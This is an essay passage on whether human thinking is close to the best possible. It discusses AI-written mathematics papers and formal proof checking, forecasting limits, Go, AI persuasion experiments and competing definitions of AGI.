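Mathematics is a good place to look for such evidence, because people can sometimes check a proof without understanding it. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. The computer showed that if it contained any of them, a smaller map would also need five colours, which is impossible.

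The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed the idea of a proof, because no mathematician could survey all of it. But mathematicians understand its strategy, and each step is simple. There are too many steps to check by hand, so the proof shows a limit on human time and patience, not on the concepts people can form.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are harder to classify. An unreleased model wrote them, and they cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly 9 per cent of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions in 63 per cent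 of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases in another 27 per cent.

Some of the work was wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and affected two related papers, and OpenAI revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the share of main results with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, was still about 42 per cent. Most of the results therefore still depended on experts reading the papers.

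Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for the new results as of 10 October. The proof in the code may also differ from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but mathematicians who study the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

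One claim in the collection has since gained support from elsewhere. The claim is that the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the much stronger claim that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. If the proof is correct, OpenAI's claim is true, whether or not the argument in OpenAI's paper works.

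Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that no paper accompanies it. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. But a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted the short formal statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that this was the statement the code proved. Several checking programs, some written by different people and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, and they are unlikely to all contain the same error. Nobody has read the proof, but people can recognise it as a solution because they understand the question and how the checkers work.

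A proof can pass these checks long before anyone understands it. The OpenAI manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many practical problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that people apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, described one of the paper's central constructions as "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

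This is weak evidence of closure, because she had been reading for only an evening. With the AI's help she had already identified the new construction and pieced together claims scattered through the paper, and she expected to learn a lot from it. Bad writing also contributed to the problem. Infobae quotes the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt as saying he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Experts who delete an unreadable proof can't tell whether it was nonsense, badly explained or beyond them. With a Lean certificate, they would at least know it was worth reading.

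Mathematicians can use a result before they understand it. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Weeks later, he still didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Nobody had finished checking it either, so anything he builds on it could still turn out to be invalid.

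### Cloud laws

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, suggests that much of nature may be usable in this way. He uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities of cause and effect that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for any individual to grasp or explain to others. His example is language, where researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind how people communicate and made little progress. AI models then learned to write like people, although nobody can fully explain how they do it. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air follow similar laws.

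Language is an odd example, because even four-year-olds exploit its regularities whenever they talk. People lack a description of the rules they follow. A machine that used such a law to control the plasma in a fusion reactor would be a clearer example, since nobody has that skill by nature.

A trained AI model contains the regularity in some form, but as billions of numbers. Reading one billion of them at one per second would take about 32 years. There could still be a much shorter description that nobody has found. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with elaborate systems of circles until Johannes Kepler found that an ellipse described each orbit better. To show that something is a cloud law, someone would have to show that every description short enough for people to grasp predicts much less accurately. That would be very hard because no method can find the shortest description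 of every set of data, for reasons related to the halting problem.

If cloud laws exist, they weaken the hope that people can overcome their limits by working together. Smith argues that groups depend on what each member can grasp and pass on to the others. A team can divide up a thousand arrangements of countries, but dividing the work doesn't help with a pattern that disappears when anyone looks at only part of it. Boudry and colleagues could reply that the AI is one more tool, but if any machine counts as a tool, people and machines can't be compared.

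### When closure matters to people

A rat's inability to grasp prime numbers does it no harm unless it is in a maze that can be solved only by using them. There it goes hungry, even though it wants only the food and has no interest in mathematics. Similarly, a problem that people are unable to solve refutes the claim that human thought is sufficient for what humans care about if they want the answer or something that depends on it. They don't have to know about that dependence or be able to state the problem.

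Whether other minds could do better also matters. McGinn calls a problem that humans can't solve relatively closed if some possible minds could solve it, and absolutely closed if none could. He leaves open which applies to consciousness. Failure to solve an absolutely closed problem, like failure to solve the general halting problem, wouldn't show that human thought is inferior.

Some people want to know how the brain produces consciousness, and if McGinn is right, human thought is not sufficient for that goal. Other goals depend less on the answer. Surgeons have operated on unconscious patients since the 1840s without a theory of consciousness. But a family may want to know whether a relative who can't respond is in pain, and without the relative's own report, a good answer may require a theory that nobody has.

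Mathematicians want different things from a proof. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), another summary of the Financial Times report, describes two reactions to the results of 2026. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, thinks it is important to know both what the answer is and why it is right. A proof that nobody can follow doesn't explain why, even if many programs have checked it. Marcus du Sautoy said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. His 40 years of work are evidence that human thought with simpler tools wasn't sufficient for what he wanted in the time he had, even if mathematicians would have found the answer eventually.

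## How much room there is above human performance

Du Sautoy's 40 years on one conjecture suggest that a better mathematician could have got much further. But mathematics may be unusual. Some people think that on most tasks that matter, the best human performance is already close to the best possible, so even a far more intelligent machine would do only slightly better. Experiments can test this version of the sufficiency claim.

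### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation. They think most real work doesn't depend on long calculations at high speed or on quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people stay in charge of the whole system. On many other tasks, they argue, randomness in the events themselves causes a lot of error that can't be removed, and people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will have little room to outperform people at forecasting elections, and they predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

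In March 2026, Chollet conjectured that smart people are already fairly close to an upper bound on intelligence. He based this on his view of intelligence as a conversion ratio, which is roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to do new things. Such a ratio has a maximum, just as an engine can't get more energy out of its fuel than the fuel contains. Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

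We can't infer how close people are to a maximum from the fact that one exists. If people are 90 per cent as efficient as the best possible mind, that mind would be only about 1.1 times as efficient as they are, but if they are 10 per cent as efficient, it would be ten times as efficient.

In July 2026 Noah Smith suggested that people may have almost reached the maximum in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in very little data and turning them into judgement. No mind can extract more information from data than the data contain. Better data may not help much either if a system is chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error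 by 1,024.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson saw no reason to think that human brains are near a physical limit. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited supply of energy all restricted their size. Evolution also didn't select for skill in subjects such as algebraic number theory, which didn't help our ancestors survive. Pinker, a psychologist, replied that "superintelligence" is like Superman's powers, something we can imagine but will never encounter. He thought that progress would depend on the obstacles in each field, and that nobody would cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures.

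Aaronson's argument is a good reason to doubt that the brain is the best possible thinking machine, but it doesn't show how much better than humans a machine could be at any particular task. For example, brains didn't evolve to play noughts and crosses, but most people can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon, so a machine can't play it better.

### The error that a perfect forecaster would make

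Forecasting shows how a task can have a ceiling. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and a perfect forecaster gives it exactly that probability. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster gets 0.3², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. On average, the score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Nobody with the same information can expect to do better than this. Someone who says 0.6 has an expected score of

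0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22.

In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second comes from the forecaster's error. A forecast that is off by ten percentage points has an expected score only 0.01 worse than one that matches the true chance, so people could make noticeable mistakes and still be close to the best possible score.

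But the floor of 0.21 applies only to someone who can't learn anything more about the event. Suppose the event is a candidate's victory, and a private poll will show either that her chance is 0.9 or that it is 0.5, with each result equally likely. Before the poll, her chance is 0.7, the average of the two. A perfect forecaster who has seen the poll has an expected score of

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17.

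The floor has fallen from 0.21 to 0.17, although nothing about the election has changed. A forecaster who knew how everyone would vote could score 0. So an error can be irreducible only given the information a forecaster has, and people can easily mistake what they don't know for chance.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw a related distinction between uncertainty that more measurements can resolve and uncertainty about how the future will unfold. In early 2025 astronomers thought the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The outcome was already fixed, and more measurements settled the matter. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the risk of nuclear war in the next decade depends largely on future events, which nobody can measure now. Elections involve both kinds of uncertainty, because many voters decide weeks beforehand and a few change their minds on the way to the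 polling station.

Some public information is also of little use to people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. Someone who can't read Amharic or has only an hour can't get as close to the floor as a reasoner that reads everything.

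*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that people can't tell how random the world is because they understand too little of it. As one example, it reports that predictions of proteins' shapes levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy until Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. A better method removed most of the remaining error, much of which a sceptic might earlier have blamed on the complexity of proteins. The earlier predictions came from skilled teams with computers, so the example is a fair test of people with tools. But AlphaFold depended on data from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

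### When thinking is not what takes the time

Other sceptics accept that machines may think much better than people but doubt that this would achieve much. A physicist may have to wait weeks for a shipment of a rare metal, and better thinking won't make it arrive sooner. Bronze Age smiths would have needed hotter furnaces to make steel, however clever they were. Even a brilliant plan also needs other people to pay for it and carry it out.

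If better thinking can't speed up a share x of a job, it can make the whole job at most 1/x times as fast, even if the thinking takes no time. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent on experiments and 20 on thinking. Then x is 0.8, and the project can go at most 1.25 times as fast. If experiments took only 5 of those weeks, the limit would be 20 times as fast. The formula 1/(1 − x), which people sometimes give instead, is correct only if x is the share that thinking can speed up. For the first project, using it with x = 0.8 would wrongly give a limit of five times.

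The limit assumes that a better thinker would follow the same steps. Suppose the 80 weeks consist of ten eight-week experiments, and a better thinker could learn as much from four. Those four would take 32 weeks, so with instant thinking the project could go about 3.1 times as fast. The navy's slow progress against scurvy is a real example.

Some sceptics also use the history of physics to argue that adding intelligence doesn't help much. Far more people can become physicists now than in the early twentieth century, yet the sceptics see no matching rise in discoveries as important as general relativity. This may be because experiments have become larger and slower. But early physicists may also have solved the easier problems, and adding more minds of the same kind may not have the same effect as adding one much better mind.

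A bottleneck can explain why people haven't reached some goal, because better thinking would make little difference until someone removed the bottleneck. But people might still think much less well than is possible.

### Chess and Go

Chess players misjudged how long they would stay ahead of machines. According to *ai is not normal technology*, the chess master David Levy made a bet in 1968 that he would not lose to a computer in the next decade, and he was right. He said in 1996 that he would stake his life on a 6–0 victory for Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov won only 4–2 and lost the rematch in 1997.

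Kasparov then promoted chess between teams that combined people and computers, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams were better than the strongest computer alone. *ai is not normal technology* estimates that people had stopped adding anything to these teams by about 2013. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the human partner can now do little better than defer to the machine.

They attribute the machine's advantage to its speed. This is largely right about Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, but speed isn't the whole explanation. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to judge each possible move without searching ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It benefited indirectly from speed, because it learned from billions of judgements by Stockfish, a program that searches very quickly. But once trained,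 it could play extremely well by recognising good moves, which is how people are supposed to make up for their slow calculation.

Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, better shows how well experts can judge their distance from perfection. Professionals had long discussed how they would do against a perfect player, and they commonly guessed that they would need a head start of two to four extra stones placed on the board before play began.

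In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one. Around the following New Year, an improved version won 60 online games against leading professionals and lost none. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, wrote that no human had touched the edge of the truth of Go. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave him a two-stone head start and still beat him.

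The professionals' guess may therefore have been reasonable. A perfect player might be able to give them more than four stones, but nobody can check, because no program is known to play perfectly. A player who is two stones stronger can win almost every game, even though two stones sounds like a small gap in a game that often lasts more than 200 moves. Whether people are "close" to perfect play therefore depends on whether we measure the gap in stones or in wins.

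Go also shows that a long period without much improvement needn't mean that people have reached a limit. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals had devoted their lives to the game for centuries and were still making mistakes that people could learn to avoid.

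### Forecasting since the sceptics' prediction

Games have fixed rules and no hidden information, so they are poor evidence about messier tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about forecasting is more useful, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a great test case. If AI forecasters match the best people and then stop improving, that level may be special. If they keep improving, AI may also surpass the best people in other skills.

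Ordinary forecasters are clearly well short of the limit on accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. At 300 days ahead, they could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. The dispute is about how much more accurate than superforecasters it is possible to be.

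Machines improved quickly at forecasting in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that the models could pass them by mid-2027. Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and AIs forecast the answers to about fifty questions. In the spring Cup, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup. But an AI won it in September, beating hundreds of other entrants and becoming the first AI to win any of the seasonal Cups, Hindustan Times reports.

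Winning one Cup is weak evidence of superior ability, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Suppose two forecasters predict the same 50 unrelated events, each with a true chance of 0.7. One always says 0.7 and the other always says 0.6. The second will still get the better total score about 22 per cent of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner has probably been lucky as well as good. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes such results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

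Larger comparisons suggest a tie. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. In the contest between ten professionals and ten bots, the professionals' lead was tiny and could easily have been chance. That contest comes closer to meeting Kapoor and Narayanan's condition that people should work in teams. None of these results shows a machine clearly beating a trained team at geopolitical forecasting, so Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction still stands.

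Weaker predictions about human superiority have done worse. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60 per cent chance that AIs would meaningfully outperform most trained people, working without AI assistance, by the end of November 2026. Superforecasters are better than most trained people, so machines that tie with them have probably passed this test or come close, depending largely on what counts as a meaningful lead. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they don't know how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, only 60 per cent of the events she calls 80 per cent likely happen.

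There are also signs that machines haven't yet reduced their error as far as possible. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that current AI forecasters can't read some web pages that people can, sometimes apply probability incorrectly, and can be too confident in their reasoning. If they match the best people despite these avoidable mistakes, forecasters without them should do better than both. The improvement might be small, because correcting an error of ten percentage points improves a Brier score by only 0.01.

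AI forecasters may also still be weaker than top human forecasters on questions that matter more to decision-makers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how its victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to the post, AIs equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but experts interviewed for it thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones. Those experts were working on a better test.

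Some of the most confident predictions about AI forecasters come from people who sell them. Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, told The Straits Times that his company's superforecaster knows that AIs will surpass him. Schwarz may be right. A clear and growing AI lead over human teams would be good evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan, and a tie that lasted for several years despite better models would be good evidence for them.

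### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against human persuaders in four experiments totalling nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

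The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, roughly the most persuasive tenth of the 1,154 people who had entered a tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations.

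| Human persuaders | Average change they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the individual human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more factual claims, but it didn't make them more persuasive by a statistically significant amount. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

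This is strong evidence that the best human persuaders were not near the limit in text conversations. It doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, though, because participants lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But Kapoor and Narayanan had already objected to such tests, because people often give to charity voluntarily. They wanted evidence that AI could persuade people to do something clearly against their own interests.

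*ai is not normal technology* cites some cases, including suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. These cases are a serious reason for concern, but they don't show that AI is better than people at this kind of persuasion, since human fraudsters and cult leaders have also persuaded people to ruin their lives. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to try to persuade participants to harm themselves in some way, which they could ethically do only at very low stakes.

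### Better thinking and more thinking

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI was more persuasive. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. The researchers made one version of the AI write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

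The AI apparently won by giving people more information in the same conversation rather than by writing better short messages. This result is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because it suggests the top debaters argue about as well as the AI when both have to be brief. Kapoor and Narayanan could add that they said their prediction might have to allow for minor human faults, including limited patience. But outside an experiment, someone who wants to win an argument has no reason to slow the AI down.

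AI forecasters can also be faster and cheaper than human teams. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares forecasts of the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system produced an estimate of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent. The AI forecasts weren't obviously better, but a team of human superforecasters could have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

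Speed may also explain some of AI forecasters' profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, skilled people can beat such markets too, but they may need hours to find one mispriced bet, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The developer didn't expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

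Doing more thinking can also make the thinking better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that AI generally has worse judgement than people, but can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. Human forecasters often use judgement as a shortcut when they don't have time for a full analysis. An AI that can do the full analysis can therefore produce an equally good forecast with poorer judgement.

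Smith therefore argues that machines could greatly increase productivity without becoming much more intelligent than people. A company can build more computers whenever it can afford them, while the number of human workers depends on how many children people had decades ago. AI could also use sensors to record the small tricks that different workers know, such as those behind Zeiss's mirrors, and suggest improvements that no single employee would think of. If machines also learned to use his "cloud laws", which people can't grasp at all, they would be doing thinking that couldn't be replaced by adding human workers.

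A machine that only works faster doesn't count against the claim that people, given enough time, can think almost as well as possible. But speed and cost matter if the claim is that human thought is enough to get people what they want. A team of experts can't help a patient who has to choose a treatment by Friday if they need until the end of next month to work out the best choice, or if she can't afford to hire them.

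## Defining intelligence with and without people as the measure

Contests in forecasting or persuasion compare people and machines on one skill at a time. Judging which is more intelligent overall requires a definition of intelligence that specifies which skills count and how to combine them. Most definitions are human-anchored: they base the tasks, the scale or the pass mark on what people can do. A few researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. Such a measure could show how human thought compares with every other possible kind, without people judging themselves by their own standards.

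### Passing for a person

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing didn't offer this as a definition of thinking. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, but he saw no need to worry about this if some machine could pass.

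In one of Turing's sample conversations, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too small. A machine that gave the right answer at once would reveal that it was a machine. For this reason, critics call the Turing test a test of humanness rather than intelligence, as *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains. People can fail it too. One judge mistook a person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

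In March 2025 judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people, according to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*. Judges who were guessing would have picked it half the time. The experimenters, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, had told the model to play a particular character, and without that instruction judges picked it only 36 per cent of the time. The model's knowledge and reasoning were the same in both cases, so the difference came from playing the character.

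### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a long list of tests instead of a judge. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100.

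| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals are out of date as a guide to the best AI, but the profile shows how uneven an AI's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as what topic it discussed with someone yesterday. A single number would hide this gap, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile. They warn that an AI that scored 90 but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

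*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory from its application to AI. Psychologists didn't develop the theory to judge machines, but the people who applied it to AI could choose the tests, weights and pass mark. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, for instance, that Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 human abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure minds, not the quality of sensors or limbs.

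GPT-5's score depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74. If those three counted for only 5 points each and the others shared 85, it would score about 49. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every ability equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

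Adding up the scores is also a choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being adequate at everything on the list, and compares several ways of averaging the scores. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score zero.

Even when judging a person, it is hard to decide whether one missing ability should matter that much. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He needed constant care, but he scored above average on intelligence tests. It would be odd to say either that he had no general intelligence or that nothing important was missing.

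The statistical method behind the list also limits it to abilities that people have to different degrees. If nobody can do something, everyone gets the same score, and no pattern appears. A machine that could hold every published paper on a disease in mind at once would get no extra marks for it, because the scale stops at what an educated adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to define human-level AI, but it means the score can't show whether human level is high.

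Individual people can still fall short, because a full score requires mastery of everything on the list, which a university degree doesn't guarantee. One sample question is about the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and another is about the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule. One memory task is to recall a grocery list, which people write down because they forget it. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a workaround when an AI makes up for poor memory with a search tool or by rereading its notes. They have a practical reason, because rereading becomes slow and takes a lot of computation when a job lasts for weeks. But their standard is closer to a person working without tools than to the people who use tools to build aircraft and run hospitals.

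### Percentiles and pay

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, they distinguished depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many tasks it can do). They measured depth by comparing systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of them, an "expert" system as well as the top tenth, a "virtuoso" system as well as the top hundredth, and a "superhuman" system better than everyone.

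These levels are easy to understand, but a percentile doesn't show how much better than people it is possible to be. A Go program that beats every professional may still be far from perfect, and a much stronger one would get the same label. Similarly, Legg and Hutter reject IQ scores as a measure of machines because an IQ is a person's position in a population, and machines could be many times better than everyone in it.

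OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered the much cruder test of whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Economic value has at least some connection with what people want, since somebody is willing to pay for the work. But the connection is loose, as parents look after their children without pay, and a poor patient may want a treatment that no company would profit from developing. Paid work is also mostly work that people can already do, so the standard has the same selection effect as a list of the tasks people take up, and leaves out tasks such as curing a disease that no one can cure.

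The standard also moves when machines improve. People used to earn a living calculating tables of logarithms. When computers could do it almost for free, the work stopped being valuable, although sailors and engineers needed correct numbers as much as ever. A machine that made most work cheap could therefore shrink the list of tasks it had to master.

### The claim that machines have already arrived

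Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that current AI already has general intelligence. They started from an informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". More exactly, they required enough breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each. They judged how much is enough by looking at clear examples of general intelligence, such as people.

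Much of their argument is about what general intelligence doesn't require. According to ZDNet Korea, they said that it need not be perfect, because physicists don't have to be as good as Einstein. It need not cover everything, since people can't move eight arms independently like an octopus. It need not work the way a human mind does, and it need not be superhuman. They distinguished three levels of evidence:

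- At the level of Turing's test, a system can hold a conversation and pass school exams.
- At the expert level, it can win a gold medal in an international competition, write complex programs and speak dozens of languages.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries and consistently beats the best experts in many fields.

They thought that AI had reached the first two levels, and that nobody should insist on the last because no person reaches it either. They answered ten common objections in a similar way. One objection was that AI can't be intelligent without a body, and they replied that people would credit a bodiless alien with intelligence if it talked to them by radio.

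This is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. But "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is ambiguous. If it covers every task that at least one person can do, no individual has general intelligence, because nobody speaks dozens of languages and also does expert work in every science. If it covers only what one ordinary adult can do, GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory is a serious problem, because ordinary adults remember what they did yesterday. Chen and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both use people as the measure and can agree about what the machines do, but they reach different conclusions because they disagree about how much the machines' gaps matter.

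Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. They say the term used to mean flexible competence in new situations, and that good scores on well-known tests are poor evidence of that. Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers build language models to produce the signs by which people recognise intelligence, and he thinks it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.

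The objection is strong when engineers could train a model on the test or on something close to it, because a high score may then show little beyond preparation for that test. It is much weaker when the problem is new. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied the main idea when an amateur solved Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old mathematics problem, so the model probably had no finished solution to copy. That success doesn't show that the AI can also manage a household or learn a trade, so it is a better reply to Salvaggio than to Quattrociocchi and colleagues.

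The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that defining intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that take intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, because it doesn't separate real intelligence from imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that his find is gold and not pyrite. In Feser's view, intelligence consists of the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into statements and reason from one statement to another, and being good at mathematics or language is a result of that ability.

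The charge of circularity is only partly right. Chen and colleagues give examples of the tasks they mean, so a reader can check whether a machine does them without first deciding what "cognitive" means. The comparison with gold is a stronger objection. People who agree about everything a machine does may still disagree about whether it amounts to intelligence, and a definition that counts it as intelligence assumes the answer.

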